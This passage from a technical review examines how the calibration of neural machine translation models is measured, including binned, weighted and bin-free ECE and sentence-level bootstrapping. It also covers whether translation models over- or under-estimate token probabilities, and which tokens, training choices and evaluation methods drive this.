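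The labels can also mislead when applied to individual tokens, because Wang and colleagues group tokens by confidence alone. They call a token "under-estimated" if tokens in its confidence range are, on average, right more often than the model's probabilities imply. If the bin at 0.30 has an accuracy of 0.45, every token in it gets the label, including rare names, even if the model gets only 20% of those right and so over-estimates them. If a class of words makes up a large share of the under-estimated tokens, that may only mean that such words tend to have low probabilities.

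### Starting from correctness

Some studies measure the share of correct words that had low confidence and, separately, the share of wrong words that had high confidence. The 24.9% and 35.8% that Lu and colleagues reported are measures of this kind, though they don't give the cutoffs for "low" and "high" in the text.

A calibrated model can score high on both over-estimation and under-estimation. Suppose a model gives 500 tokens a confidence of 0.9 and another 500 a confidence of 0.5, and is right on 450 of the first group and 250 of the second.

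| Confidence | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 450 | 50 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 250 | 0.50 |
| All tokens | 700 | 300 | 0.70 |

Calibration compares accuracy with confidence within each row. They are equal in every row, so O and U are both zero. The measures that start from correctness compare counts within each column. Of the 700 correct tokens, 250 (35.7%) have low confidence, and of the 300 wrong tokens, 50 (16.7%) have high confidence. If the model had instead given 900 tokens a confidence of 0.9 and 100 a confidence of 0.5 while remaining calibrated, these percentages would be 5.8% and 64.3%.

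A calibrated model could produce both of the percentages in Lu and colleagues. It would do so if 653 of every 1,000 words had a confidence of 0.863 and the other 347 had a confidence of 0.538. A miscalibrated model could produce the same two percentages, so they don't show whether Lu and colleagues' model was calibrated. To find out, one would need the accuracy and the average probability for the high-probability words and the low-probability words separately.

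The two percentages describe how well probabilities separate right words from wrong ones. A common summary of this is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct word has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. On a separate set of 250 labelled sentences, Lu and colleagues got an AUROC of 72.59% for the translation model's own probabilities, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The calibrated model in the table scores 73.8%. Squaring all of that model's probabilities would turn 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25, so it would under-estimate everywhere, but the AUROC wouldn't change because the tokens would stay in the same order.

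### Counting the whole vocabulary

The measures so far use only the probability of the token that the model produced. Kumar and Sarawagi wanted to check the other probabilities as well, because beam search compares several candidates at each step. Their weighted ECE, which they computed under teacher forcing, puts every vocabulary entry, at every one of L steps, into a bin according to its own probability:

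$$\text{weighted ECE} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{b}\,\Bigl|\sum_{t}\;\sum_{y:\,P_t(y)\in I_b} P_t(y)\,\bigl(\delta_t(y)-P_t(y)\bigr)\Bigr|$$

Here $I_b$ is the range of probabilities that bin b covers, and $\delta_t(y)$ is 1 if entry y is the reference token at step t and 0 otherwise. The bracketed term is the entry's error, and $P_t(y)$ weights it.

The weight keeps unlikely entries from dominating the result. In a vocabulary of 32,000, nearly all entries are wrong and have probabilities close to zero, so without the weight they would fill the bottom bin with tiny errors. Nixon and colleagues avoid the same problem by ignoring probabilities below a cut-off such as 0.01 or 0.001.

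The weight also makes it possible to show that a model errs mostly in one direction. At each step the probabilities add up to 1, and exactly one entry is the reference token, so without weights the errors over the whole vocabulary add up to zero. The net gap is then zero for every model, and O always equals U. Likewise, if researchers divide the vocabulary at each step into likely and unlikely entries, a model that gives the likely ones too much probability in total must give the unlikely ones too little.

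The weighted measure is the ECE of a large sample of tokens drawn at random from the model's own distribution, where entry y is drawn with probability $P_t(y)$. This makes it relevant to chatbots, which usually draw tokens at random. It can be split into two directions as before, except that the formula subtracts confidence from correctness, so negative bins are the over-estimated ones.

Kumar and Sarawagi illustrate weighted ECE with two distributions over three tokens, where the first token is correct. The first distribution gives the tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the second gives them 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Ordinary ECE is 0.5 for both, and they report a weighted ECE of 0.42 for the first and 0.5 for the second. But the terms printed for the first distribution are 0.24, 0.01 and 0.25, which add up to 0.50. The example therefore doesn't show the intended advantage of weighting,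 although the reasons for weighting still hold.

They call this weighted version ECE in their results. Their values for six translation models, from 2.9 to 9.8, therefore aren't comparable with the ECE in other papers, which covers only the top-ranked or generated token.

### An estimate without bins

Berta and colleagues developed V-ECE for classifiers. It avoids both the choice of bins and the upward bias, and it also applies to tokens if the two classes are "correct" and "wrong". Each token has a confidence p and a label y, which is 1 if the token is correct and 0 if it isn't.

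1. Divide the sentences at random into groups, for example five.
2. Set one group aside and use the others to fit a recalibration function. This is a function that takes a confidence and returns an estimate of the accuracy at that confidence.
3. Apply it to every token in the group set aside. If the result is below p, record p − y. If it is above p, record y − p. If it equals p, record zero.
4. Repeat for each group and average all the recorded values.

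Suppose the function returns 0.85 for the 500 tokens with a confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.80. Because 0.85 is below 0.92, each of the 400 correct tokens contributes 0.92 − 1 = −0.08 and each of the 100 wrong ones contributes 0.92. The average is 0.12, which equals the gap between confidence and accuracy even though 0.85 was the wrong accuracy. The result is correct as long as the function returns a value on the same side of p as the true accuracy. If it had returned 0.95, the average would have been −0.12.

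Berta and colleagues derive this as a difference in risk, meaning average loss. They define a loss for replacing the probability p with another value. This loss is zero if p is unchanged. Moving p toward the true accuracy lowers the expected loss, and moving it away raises it. The calibration error is the largest reduction that any recalibration function could achieve. When tested on data it hasn't seen, a function fitted to real data may fall short of that maximum but can't exceed it on average, so the estimate is on average a lower bound on the true error.

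Binned ECE can be written as the same kind of average, but it uses the same tokens to choose each bin's side and to compute the score, so a bin that is off by chance still adds to the total. In V-ECE, a side chosen because of noise in one set of sentences is as likely to be wrong as right in another, so the contributions cancel.

Berta and colleagues tested the method on simulated labels so that they would know the true calibration error. They took the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers, fitted a model of how accuracy varied with the predicted probability, and drew new labels from that model. The median V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true error, compared with 133% for ordinary ECE with 15 equal-width bins. ECE with equal-mass bins was about as accurate as V-ECE but overestimated the error. By default V-ECE recalibrates with an ensemble of decision trees, but a simple three-parameter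 curve did slightly better on this task, presumably because the recalibrated probability only has to fall on the correct side of the original prediction. The classifiers all worked on tabular data, so the percentages may differ for translation.

The total splits into two one-sided estimates. For N tokens and a recalibration function r,

$$\hat O = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,r(p_i)<p_i}(p_i-y_i) \qquad\qquad \hat U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,r(p_i)>p_i}(y_i-p_i)$$

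where r is always the function fitted without token i's sentence. Each is a lower bound on its own part of the error. In simulations by Berta and colleagues, the split found no under-confidence in a model that was purely over-confident, and it divided the error evenly for a model with equal amounts of each.

These formulas differ from the published ones in one respect that matters a great deal for tokens. Berta and colleagues define direction relative to the class with the higher predicted probability. If a two-class model gives class 1 a probability of 0.3 and class 2 a probability of 0.7, but the true chance of each is 0.5, the model is over-confident in class 2. For a token with a confidence of 0.3 in a group whose accuracy is 0.5, the same rule uses the 0.7 probability that the token is wrong, and so counts the model as over-confident.

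That reading makes little sense for a token probability, because a token at 0.3 may well be the model's first choice out of 32,000. Tokens of this kind are right more than 30% of the time, so the model under-estimates them. In the 1,000-token example, the published rule would count the bottom bin as over-confident and give an over-part of 0.09 and an under-part of zero. Keeping the sign the same for every token fixes this, because p above accuracy then always means over-estimation. The lower bound still holds, because the proof only requires a one-sided distance that is convex and equals zero at p.

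The difference between the two estimates is still the net gap, as long as r never returns exactly p. Both estimates therefore fall short of the true O and U by the same amount on average. Either one can be negative in a particular sample, which usually means the sample has too little evidence of an error in that direction. Berta and colleagues replace negative totals with zero, which can only bring a single estimate closer to the truth but slightly weakens the lower bound. If this is done separately for each direction, the difference between the estimates may also no longer equal the net gap, so it is better to publish the raw values as well.

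### Resampling sentences

The proof of the lower bound and the earlier noise figures for the calibrated model both assume independent data points. Tokens in the same sentence aren't independent, since one misread phrase can cause errors in several words in a row, so the V-ECE procedure above splits the data by sentence rather than by token.

Ignoring the dependence between tokens makes results look more certain than they are. Suppose the 1,000 tokens come from 50 sentences of 20 tokens each, and the errors of any two tokens in the same sentence have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the net gap is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times its value for independent tokens, and the standard error rises from about 0.014 to 0.024. A net gap of 0.03 is more than two standard errors from zero if the tokens are independent, but only 1.2 standard errors from zero with this correlation.

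A bootstrap over sentences accounts for this without requiring the correlation to be known. Each round draws 50 sentences at random from the original 50, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. O, U and the net gap are then computed from all the tokens in the drawn sentences. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results for each quantity gives an approximate 95% interval. If the test set consists of long documents, whose sentences share names and terminology, drawing whole documents is safer.

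Resampling measures scatter but doesn't reveal bias, which Roelofs and colleagues point out is a separate problem. Binned U can't be negative, and noise makes it positive in practically every resample, so its interval will lie above zero even for a model that never under-estimates. The raw V-ECE estimate of U can fall below zero, so it doesn't have this problem. Combining V-ECE with the bootstrap requires putting all copies of a sentence in the same group, because otherwise the recalibration function would be tested on sentences it was fitted to.

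## In which direction do translation models err, and on which tokens?

Dedicated translation models mostly over-estimate token probabilities. They also under-estimate, mainly on tokens they give low probabilities, but the evidence for this at inference comes almost entirely from Wang and colleagues. Under teacher forcing, results vary with the model and its training data. Some models are nearly calibrated, others have an ECE above ten points, and at least one slightly under-estimates.

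### Six systems under teacher forcing

Kumar and Sarawagi tested six publicly available, pre-trained systems. Five were LSTMs, an older kind of network that carries a running summary of the sentence from one token to the next, and three of those used Google's GNMT design. The sixth was a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Kumar and Sarawagi expected little error under teacher forcing but found some in all six.

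| System | Weighted ECE (points) | Overall direction |
|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese, LSTM | 9.8 | over-estimation |
| English–German, GNMT, 8 layers | 5.0 | over-estimation |
| English–German, GNMT, 4 layers | 4.8 | over-estimation |
| German–English, LSTM | 3.5 | over-estimation |
| German–English, GNMT | 3.3 | over-estimation |
| English–German, Transformer | 2.9 | slight under-estimation |

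The English–Vietnamese system over-estimated its accuracy in its top confidence bin, where its average confidence was 0.98 and its accuracy was 0.82. Kumar and Sarawagi attribute the Transformer's shift to under-estimation to label smoothing, which trains a model to give the reference token a probability slightly below 1. The Transformer also has a different architecture, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of label smoothing from that of architecture.

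The end-of-sentence token was much worse calibrated than the others. The LSTM systems over-estimated it and the Transformer under-estimated it. When the four-layer English–German system predicted the end of a sentence with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, the reference ended there only 60% of the time. Calibration on other tokens roughly followed each model's overall curve. Each sentence has only one end token, so even large errors on it have little effect on a model's overall ECE.

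Kumar and Sarawagi also divided the vocabulary into likely entries (the head) and unlikely ones (the tail). The LSTM systems gave the head too much probability and the tail too little, and the Transformer did the reverse. Any excess in the head requires an equal shortfall in the tail, so these aren't separate errors. Under-estimation in the tail also differs from under-estimation of low-confidence output, because the signed gap covers only tokens the model outputs, and most tail entries are words it doesn't output at that step.

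Calibration also varied with attention, the set of weights that determines how much each source word contributes to the next prediction. Attention has high entropy when the weight is spread over many source words. In four of the five LSTM systems, ECE was higher at high-entropy steps (13.0 points against 9.0 for English–Vietnamese). In the German–English GNMT system, ECE was lower at these steps (2.3 against 3.8), except among predictions with probabilities between 0.8 and 1. These ECE figures don't show whether the models over-estimated or under-estimated the probabilities.

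### Calibrated tokens and under-estimated sentences

Some models of that period were well calibrated under teacher forcing. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) describe an English–French model trained on 35.5 million sentence pairs as well calibrated at the token level. Kumar and Sarawagi found the same in initial measurements of a model from the same software package.

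Ott and colleagues also checked sets of whole translations, using beam search to collect 200 candidates for each source sentence. On average, the candidates' probabilities under the model added up to 22.4%. The human reference was among the candidates about as often as their total probability implied.

Ott and colleagues found that the translation model often gives individual good translations too little probability because it spreads its probability over too many sentences. They compared pairs of human translations of the same sentence with pairs drawn at random from the model. The human pairs had an average BLEU overlap of 44.5 and the model's pairs 28.6, so the model's translations varied more than the human ones.

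A model can badly under-estimate a sentence's probability even if its token probabilities are close to calibrated, because small errors multiply. If each of 25 token probabilities is 2% lower than it should be, their product is about 40% too low. Evidence that a model under-estimates whole translations is therefore only weak evidence that its token probabilities are noticeably miscalibrated.

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) tested an English–German Transformer on next-token prediction, given the correct earlier tokens. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.9 points with label smoothing and 5.6 without. Such results led to the view that label-smoothed translation models were well calibrated. Wang and colleagues set out to test this view at inference.

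### The same models at inference

Wang and colleagues trained six-layer Transformers on 1.9 million English–Japanese, 4.5 million English–German and 20.6 million Chinese–English sentence pairs. They measured calibration on validation sentences, both under teacher forcing and at inference. The average calibration gap for English–German rose from 1.39 points under teacher forcing to 15.83 at inference, and calibration also worsened considerably for the other two pairs. Part of the increase may come from the switch to TER labels at inference.

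At inference, the models over-estimated their accuracy on high-confidence tokens and under-estimated it on low-confidence ones. Over-estimation was more common in the English–German model, where 39.7% of tokens fell in over-estimated bins and 14.1% in under-estimated ones, though the exact shares depend on a threshold that the paper doesn't state.

The imbalance may arise partly because beam search produces few low-confidence tokens. In the English–French model that Ott and colleagues studied, only 20% of beam-search tokens had a probability below 0.7. A large gap at the low end of the reliability diagram can therefore involve relatively few tokens.

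Kumar and Sarawagi found slight under-estimation in an English–German Transformer, while Wang and colleagues found mostly over-estimation in another. The two studies used different models and also measured calibration differently. Kumar and Sarawagi supplied the reference's earlier tokens, required an exact match, and scored the whole vocabulary. Wang and colleagues let the model continue from its own output, used TER labels, and scored only the tokens it produced. Their inference results also seem to omit the end-of-sentence token, which is the worst-calibrated token under teacher forcing. The example in their published code lists one probability for each visible token and none for the end of the sentence.

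Under-estimation was more serious on English–Japanese than on Chinese–English, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller English–Japanese training set. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in language and text. Japanese output might be harder to match to a single reference, or its word order might leave the model less certain early in the sentence. To isolate the effect of data size, they would have needed to train on different amounts of data for the same language pair.

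### What "relative change" measures

Wang and colleagues also studied which kinds of token tend to be miscalibrated. The validation sets were too small for this, so they set aside 100,000 sentences from the training data, retrained the models on the rest, and translated the held-out sentences. They counted a bin as miscalibrated if its gap exceeded the inference ECE on the development data. That threshold is about 16 points for English–German, so a bin with a gap of 10 points counts as well calibrated.

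The references for held-out training sentences are also less reliable than those in a curated test set. Ott and colleagues found that in between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs in the WMT14 English–German and English–French data, the target sentence largely copies the source. Wang and colleagues took their English–German data from the same collection. If a reference is an English sentence, TER counts almost every German word in the output as an error, which makes the model look over-confident. Copies are too rare to explain a 16-point gap, but other faults, such as references that translate only part of the source, have the same effect.

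To compare kinds of token, Wang and colleagues calculate a relative change separately for each direction:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\text{share among miscalibrated tokens} - \text{share among all tokens}}{\text{share among all tokens}}$$

In Chinese–English translation, high-frequency tokens made up 87.6% of all tokens and 77.3% of over-estimated ones. Their relative change is (77.3 − 87.6)/87.6, or −11.76%, which means a high-frequency token was about 12% less likely than the average token to be in an over-estimated bin.

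The remaining 12.4% of tokens supplied 22.7% of the over-estimated ones, 83% more than their share of all tokens. Wang and colleagues write that low-frequency tokens "contribute more to over-estimation". This is true of the rate, but high-frequency tokens still made up more than three quarters of the over-estimated total.

The measure's possible range also depends on how common a kind of token is. High-frequency tokens couldn't exceed +14% here even if every over-estimated token were high-frequency, while a kind that makes up 5% of the text could reach +1,900%. Comparing values between common and rare kinds of token can therefore be misleading.

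A more serious limitation is that the labels depend on confidence alone. A high relative change for verbs therefore means only that the model often gives verbs confidences in a range where it errs overall. It does not show that the model over-estimates verbs.

### Which tokens fall in the miscalibrated ranges

Wang and colleagues divided tokens by frequency into the 3,000 most common, the next 9,000, and the rest. Tokens in the two rarer groups were over-represented among both over-estimated and under-estimated tokens, while the most common tokens were under-represented among both on all three language pairs. On the larger datasets, the rarer tokens were less over-represented among under-estimated tokens.

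"Under-estimated" can also mean that a model doesn't write rare words often enough. Ott and colleagues found that random samples from a model matched the word frequencies of human text, except for extremely rare words. Beam search produced too few rare words and too many common ones.

They confirmed this by replacing ten words in the training data with one of two invented alternatives, in controlled proportions. Random sampling reproduced the proportions, while beam search exaggerated the share of the more common alternative. So a model can learn the right frequency for a word and still write it too rarely, because the decoding rule favors more likely words. This is weak evidence about whether the model gives the word too low a probability when it does write it.

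Wang and colleagues divided each output sentence into thirds and found that under-estimated tokens were more common in the first third, especially in Japanese output. A likely reason is that more choices are open at the start of a sentence, which lowers confidence, but they didn't test this.

Over-estimated tokens were spread evenly over the three parts. This doesn't rule out the idea that the model's early mistakes lead to more mistakes later, because the analysis gives all tokens in the same confidence bin the same label. If tokens with a confidence of 0.9 were right 85% of the time at the start of a sentence and 65% of the time at the end, the analysis wouldn't detect the difference.

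The fertility of a token in a translation is the number of source tokens that an automatic word aligner matches to it. In English–German translation, "Krankenversicherung" has a fertility of 2 because it corresponds to "health insurance". When "sich erinnern" translates "remember", two German tokens share one English token, so Wang and colleagues put both in the category for fertilities between 0 and 1. A token with no counterpart in the source has a fertility of 0, as "the" often does in translations from Chinese, which has no articles.

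Tokens with a fertility of 2 or more were heavily over-represented among under-estimated tokens. Tokens that shared a source token with others were less often under-estimated and more often over-estimated, increasingly so on larger datasets. The paper's introduction states that tokens with a fertility below 1 are over-estimated, but in the detailed results for Chinese–English, tokens with a fertility of 0 were under-estimated.

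Nouns, verbs and adjectives were more often miscalibrated than prepositions, determiners and punctuation. Verbs were mainly over-estimated. Adjectives were under-estimated on the two larger datasets, which Wang and colleagues found surprising.

Finally, they compared whole words with the fragments the tokenizer makes when it splits a word. Fragments were over-represented in both directions on every language pair, and whole words were under-represented in both.

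These findings overlap a great deal. Tokenizers mostly split rare words, and rare words are more likely to be nouns than prepositions, so the fragments of one rare noun could contribute to the results for frequency, part of speech and word fragments. Wang and colleagues note that fragments behave like low-frequency tokens, but they don't report whether fragments are miscalibrated more often than whole words of the same frequency. The linguistic findings all come from this one paper, which used one reference translation per sentence.

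### Do the two directions go with different translation errors?

Wang and colleagues compared the direction of miscalibration with three types of error: mistranslated words, surplus words (over-translation) and missing words (under-translation). They report cosine similarities, which are 1 when two labels fall on exactly the same tokens and 0 when they have no tokens in common.

| Translation error | Direction | English–Japanese | English–German | Chinese–English | All |
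|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing words | under-estimation | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Missing words | over-estimation | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Surplus words | under-estimation | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Surplus words | over-estimation | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Mistranslation | under-estimation | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Mistranslation | over-estimation | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

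They conclude that over-estimation is associated with mistranslated and surplus words, and under-estimation with missing ones. The similarities are modest. The highest average is 0.39, so if mistranslated and over-estimated tokens were equally common, 61% of the mistranslated tokens would not be over-estimated. For missing words, the similarities for over-estimation and under-estimation differ by 0.06 on average and not at all on Chinese–English, the largest dataset.

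It's also hard to judge the figures without knowing what chance would produce. The usual formula for two yes-or-no labels divides the number of tokens with both labels by the square root of the product of their separate counts:

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{n_{AB}}{\sqrt{n_A\,n_B}}$$

Two unrelated labels that cover shares a and b of the tokens have an expected similarity of √(ab), so common labels score higher by chance than rare ones. The earlier table classes 39.7% of the English–German tokens as over-estimated and 14.1% as under-estimated. If 30% of the tokens are mistranslated, the scores expected by chance would be about 0.35 for over-estimation and 0.21 for under-estimation. The reported values are 0.42 and 0.17, so more than half of the difference between them would appear even if miscalibration were unrelated to mistranslation.

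The same adjustment strengthens the result for missing words. Under-estimation scores slightly higher than over-estimation on English–German (0.28 against 0.24), even though over-estimation covers more tokens and would score higher by chance. With these shares, an under-estimated token would be about twice as likely as an over-estimated one to have the missing-word label. This calculation is rough because the shares come from different sentences and possibly a different threshold.

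The chance calculation above may not apply, because it assumes the usual formula for cosine similarity and Wang and colleagues don't say which formula they used. In a related table, correct tokens have an average similarity of 0.57 with well-calibrated predictions and 0.43 with miscalibrated ones, while errors have 0.42 and 0.58. In five of the six rows for individual language pairs, the two values add up to exactly 1, and in the sixth they add up to 0.99. Proportions would add up this way, but cosine similarities generally wouldn't.

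### Later measurements

In *Disentangling the Roles of Target-Side Transfer and Regularization in Multilingual Machine Translation*, Meng and Monz (2024) used the TER-based method of Wang and colleagues to measure inference calibration on English–German. They trained Transformers on 100,000 and 1 million sentence pairs, with label smoothing of 0.2, double the usual value. The model trained on the smaller set was seriously over-confident. Adding a small amount of training data for other target languages, especially ones unlike German, improved calibration at both sizes by reducing the number of predictions with probabilities above 0.9. Larger amounts helped the model trained on the smaller set mainly by making its translations more accurate.

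This supports the finding that translation models over-estimate at inference. It also casts some doubt on the idea that small datasets lead to under-estimation, since the 100,000-pair model had far less data than any of Wang and colleagues' models. The model may still have under-estimated its low-confidence tokens, but Meng and Monz don't report the two directions separately.

Two studies on small datasets have similarly large errors but measured something else. Lee, Cheung and Zhang (2022), in *Adaptive Label Smoothing with Self-Knowledge in Natural Language Generation*, report these results for ordinary training and for uniform label smoothing:

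| Dataset | Training pairs | ECE without smoothing | ECE with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi30K, German–English | 28,000 | 14.95 | 9.17 |
| IWSLT15, English–Vietnamese | 133,000 | 14.05 | 8.53 |
| IWSLT14, German–English | 160,000 | 12.98 | 6.43 |

The unsmoothed figures are similar to the 15.83 points that Wang and colleagues found at inference, but they were measured with correct earlier tokens. *Hard Gate Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2022) reports the same baseline values and explains that the evaluation used next-token prediction, following Müller and colleagues. Translation models can therefore be poorly calibrated under teacher forcing, and a large ECE doesn't by itself show a problem specific to inference.

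These two papers also report the direction of the errors. On IWSLT14, the model trained without smoothing had confidence above its accuracy in every bin, including the low-confidence ones. Models trained with uniform label smoothing were still over-confident. Penalizing confident predictions directly instead produced strong under-confidence, with ECEs of 44 to 48 points. Training on little data therefore does not always cause under-estimation among low-confidence tokens, and the training method can make a translation model strongly over-confident or under-confident.

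In *Focus on the Target's Vocabulary*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2022) adapted label smoothing for models whose source and target languages share a vocabulary. They report better calibration than with ordinary label smoothing in both bilingual and multilingual translation, but they don't say in their summary of the results whether the models over-estimate or under-estimate token probabilities.

Human labels offer a check on TER, but the percentages that Lu and colleagues report don't settle which way the models err either. Lu and colleagues do give a clear example of a confident mistake. The source text describes Zhang Yan, who plays Elisa, as a top-ranked actress, but the model's translation called her "a figure who loves to play", and the wrong words had high probabilities.

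None of these later studies repeats the measurement of under-estimation at inference or the linguistic analysis. A better test could use the ten extra human translations that Ott and colleagues collected for each of 500 sentences from the WMT14 English–French and English–German test sets. On English–French, the BLEU score of the same beam-search output rose from 41.6 with one reference to 81.5 with ten. Scoring English–German output with TER against all the available references would show how much over-estimation remains under a fairer criterion, and whether under-estimation at low confidence is even larger than Wang and colleagues reported.

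## Why do translation models under-estimate when classifiers usually do not?

A classifier usually has one right answer per input, and it can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident in answers it already gets right. A translation model can do this less because its training data contains different wordings for similar sentences. Label smoothing lowers its probabilities further. Neither fact fully explains the under-estimation that Wang and colleagues found among low-confidence tokens. Other explanations are plausible, but researchers have barely tested them.

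### How classifiers become over-confident

The usual training loss for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Suppose a two-category classifier gets all its training pictures right but only 75% of new ones. Raising its confidence from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the training loss from 0.05 to 0.01, so training keeps raising it. But this also raises the average loss on new pictures from 0.79 to 1.16. That loss would be lowest, at 0.56, if the confidence were 0.75.

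Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer image classifier. Late in training, its loss on test images rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping earlier would have given better probabilities but a less accurate classifier. They also found that deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE, and that strengthening the penalty on large weights lowered it, even past the strength that gave the best accuracy. They don't claim to have proved what causes the over-confidence.

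A model can be over-confident without memorizing its training data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a theoretical result that logistic regression, a much simpler method, is over-confident even with a large dataset and few parameters.

Translation models can over-fit too, but large datasets with varied wording limit over-fitting. Ott and colleagues report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which would be close to 1 if a model gave every reference token a probability near 1. Their English–French model had a perplexity of 2.54 on its training data and 2.56 on validation data, so the geometric mean probability of the reference tokens was about 0.39 on both. The model had hardly over-fitted, and making all its predictions more confident would probably have raised its training loss. Their English–German model had much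 less data and over-fitted more, with a perplexity of 5.14 on training data and 6.36 on validation data.

### Classifiers that under-estimate

Some recent classifiers also under-estimate. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The three newest designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were under-confident, while the older ones were over-confident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (9.4 points against 3.8).

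Hekler and colleagues list architecture, the scale of pre-training, data augmentation and regularization as possible causes, but they didn't train models to separate their effects. Mixup, a common form of augmentation, blends two training pictures and their labels. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has the target probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so the network learns from many examples where a confidence near 1 is wrong. This could make it under-confident on ordinary pictures, but the ImageNet comparison doesn't isolate mixup's effect.

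Over-confidence is therefore common in classifiers but not inevitable, and the training method can matter as much as the task. Five proposed causes could explain why translation models under-estimate:

| Proposed cause | Where it would produce under-estimation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Several words could come next | Wherever wording is open, if the judge accepts the alternatives | A comparison of two tasks and a small human count, without calibration measurements |
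| Label smoothing | Mainly among high-confidence tokens | Experiments with smoothing on and off |
| Little training data | Among rare words | Comparisons between datasets that also differ in other ways |
| TER credit for displaced words | Mainly among low-confidence tokens | Inference from how TER works |
| Beam search | Among unlikely tokens with likely continuations | Two beam widths, with no greedy baseline |

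### Several words could come next

Dinh and Niehues argue that a model has to divide its probability when several tokens would be correct. Suppose k tokens are valid at some step and each has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. All the probabilities sum to 1, so

$$k\,p_{\min} \le 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\min} \le \frac{1}{k}$$

With two valid tokens, the less probable one can't exceed 0.5. With four, the least probable one can't exceed 0.25.

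The bound limits only the probability of the least probable valid token, which usually isn't the one the model outputs. Three valid tokens could have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 without violating it, and greedy decoding would pick the first with a confidence of 0.90. So the bound doesn't force the model's confidence to be low. Low confidence requires training data in which translators choose different words, and a model that has learned how often they choose each one.

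To see whether this happens, Dinh and Niehues compared transcription and translation using the same speech model, Whisper Large V3, which can transcribe a recording in its original language or translate it into English. A recording normally has one correct transcript but many correct translations. Most of the chosen tokens had probabilities close to 1 in transcription, but the probabilities were much more spread out in translation from Vietnamese, German, Spanish and Chinese.

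Translation is also harder than transcription, so lower probabilities could reflect more doubt about the meaning. One Vietnamese recording, which mentions elephants and giraffes, produced low probabilities both from doubt about the meaning and from a choice between acceptable wordings. Whisper translated the second animal as "raccoons" at a step where every token had a low probability. Earlier in the sentence, after "Some animals", it divided most of the probability between a comma, "like" and "such as", any of which would have been fine.

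Dinh and Niehues therefore counted the valid options at each step. They sorted the tokens by probability and kept the small group above the last large drop. Two Vietnamese-speaking students then marked which of these tokens were valid in 50 samples. Most transcription steps had one valid token, while translation steps typically had more than one.

The students accepted 89% of the leading candidates in translation and 67% in transcription. The paper also states that only translation had groups of more than one candidate, which is hard to reconcile with the 67%. If every transcription step had a single candidate, a third of Whisper's first choices would have been wrong. Presumably, some transcription steps in the sample had several.

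This is good evidence that open wording lowers token probabilities, although the human sample is small. It doesn't show how far the probabilities fell below accuracy, because Dinh and Niehues didn't compare the two within confidence bins.

### When a confidence of 0.5 is correct

Whether divided probability counts as under-estimation depends on how we judge the tokens. Suppose half of all translators render a source sentence as "She quit" and half as "She handed in her notice". A model that has learned this gives "quit" and "handed" a probability of 0.5 each. Once it has written "handed", it gives "in", "her" and "notice" about 0.98 each. The table shows the results over many such sentences if the model always writes the longer version.

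| Judged by | "handed", confidence 0.50 | "in her notice", confidence 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| TER with one reference | accuracy 0.50, gap 0 | accuracy 0.50, gap +0.48 |
| Human reader | accuracy 1.00, gap −0.50 | accuracy 1.00, gap −0.02 |

A probability of 0.5 for "handed" is exactly right against a single reference, because half of the references contain the word. It is too low only for a judge who accepts both versions. Using more references brings the measurement closer to that judge's assessment. The chance that at least one reference contains "handed" is 0.75 with two independent references and 0.94 with four.

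The second column causes some over-estimation. When the reference is "She quit", TER counts "in her notice" as three surplus words, although the model had good reason to be confident about them. This wouldn't happen under teacher forcing, because the model would be given "quit" as the previous token and predict what follows it.

Dividing probability among several acceptable words can't by itself explain the under-estimation that Wang and colleagues measured at low confidence, because they used only one reference per sentence. With one reference, it would leave the uncertain word choice calibrated and make the words after it look over-estimated. It would explain under-estimation if people judged which words were correct.

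Classification has the same problem when people disagree about the label. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial dataset in which one group of points belongs to class 1 with probability 0.70 and class 2 with probability 0.30. A confidence of 0.70 in class 1 is calibrated if each label comes from a randomly chosen annotator. If the label is the majority vote, class 1 is always correct, and the same confidence is 30 points too low.

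Tao and colleagues then adjusted a classifier's confidence to fit the majority votes. Its ECE against the votes fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but its ECE against randomly drawn labels rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. A reference translation is like one annotator's label. A reader who accepts any good wording is more lenient than a majority vote, because the reader can also count a minority choice as correct.

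### Probability spread over whole sentences

Translation models also spread their probability over a very large number of sentences. Ott and colleagues drew 10,000 random translations of each source sentence from their English–French model, and these covered only 24.9% of the total probability on average.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, found the same spread in Transformers trained without label smoothing, so smoothing isn't necessary for it. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 translations per source sentence. On sentences held out from the training data, the samples covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. On separate test sets, they covered 6.9% to 9.1% for German and less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala.

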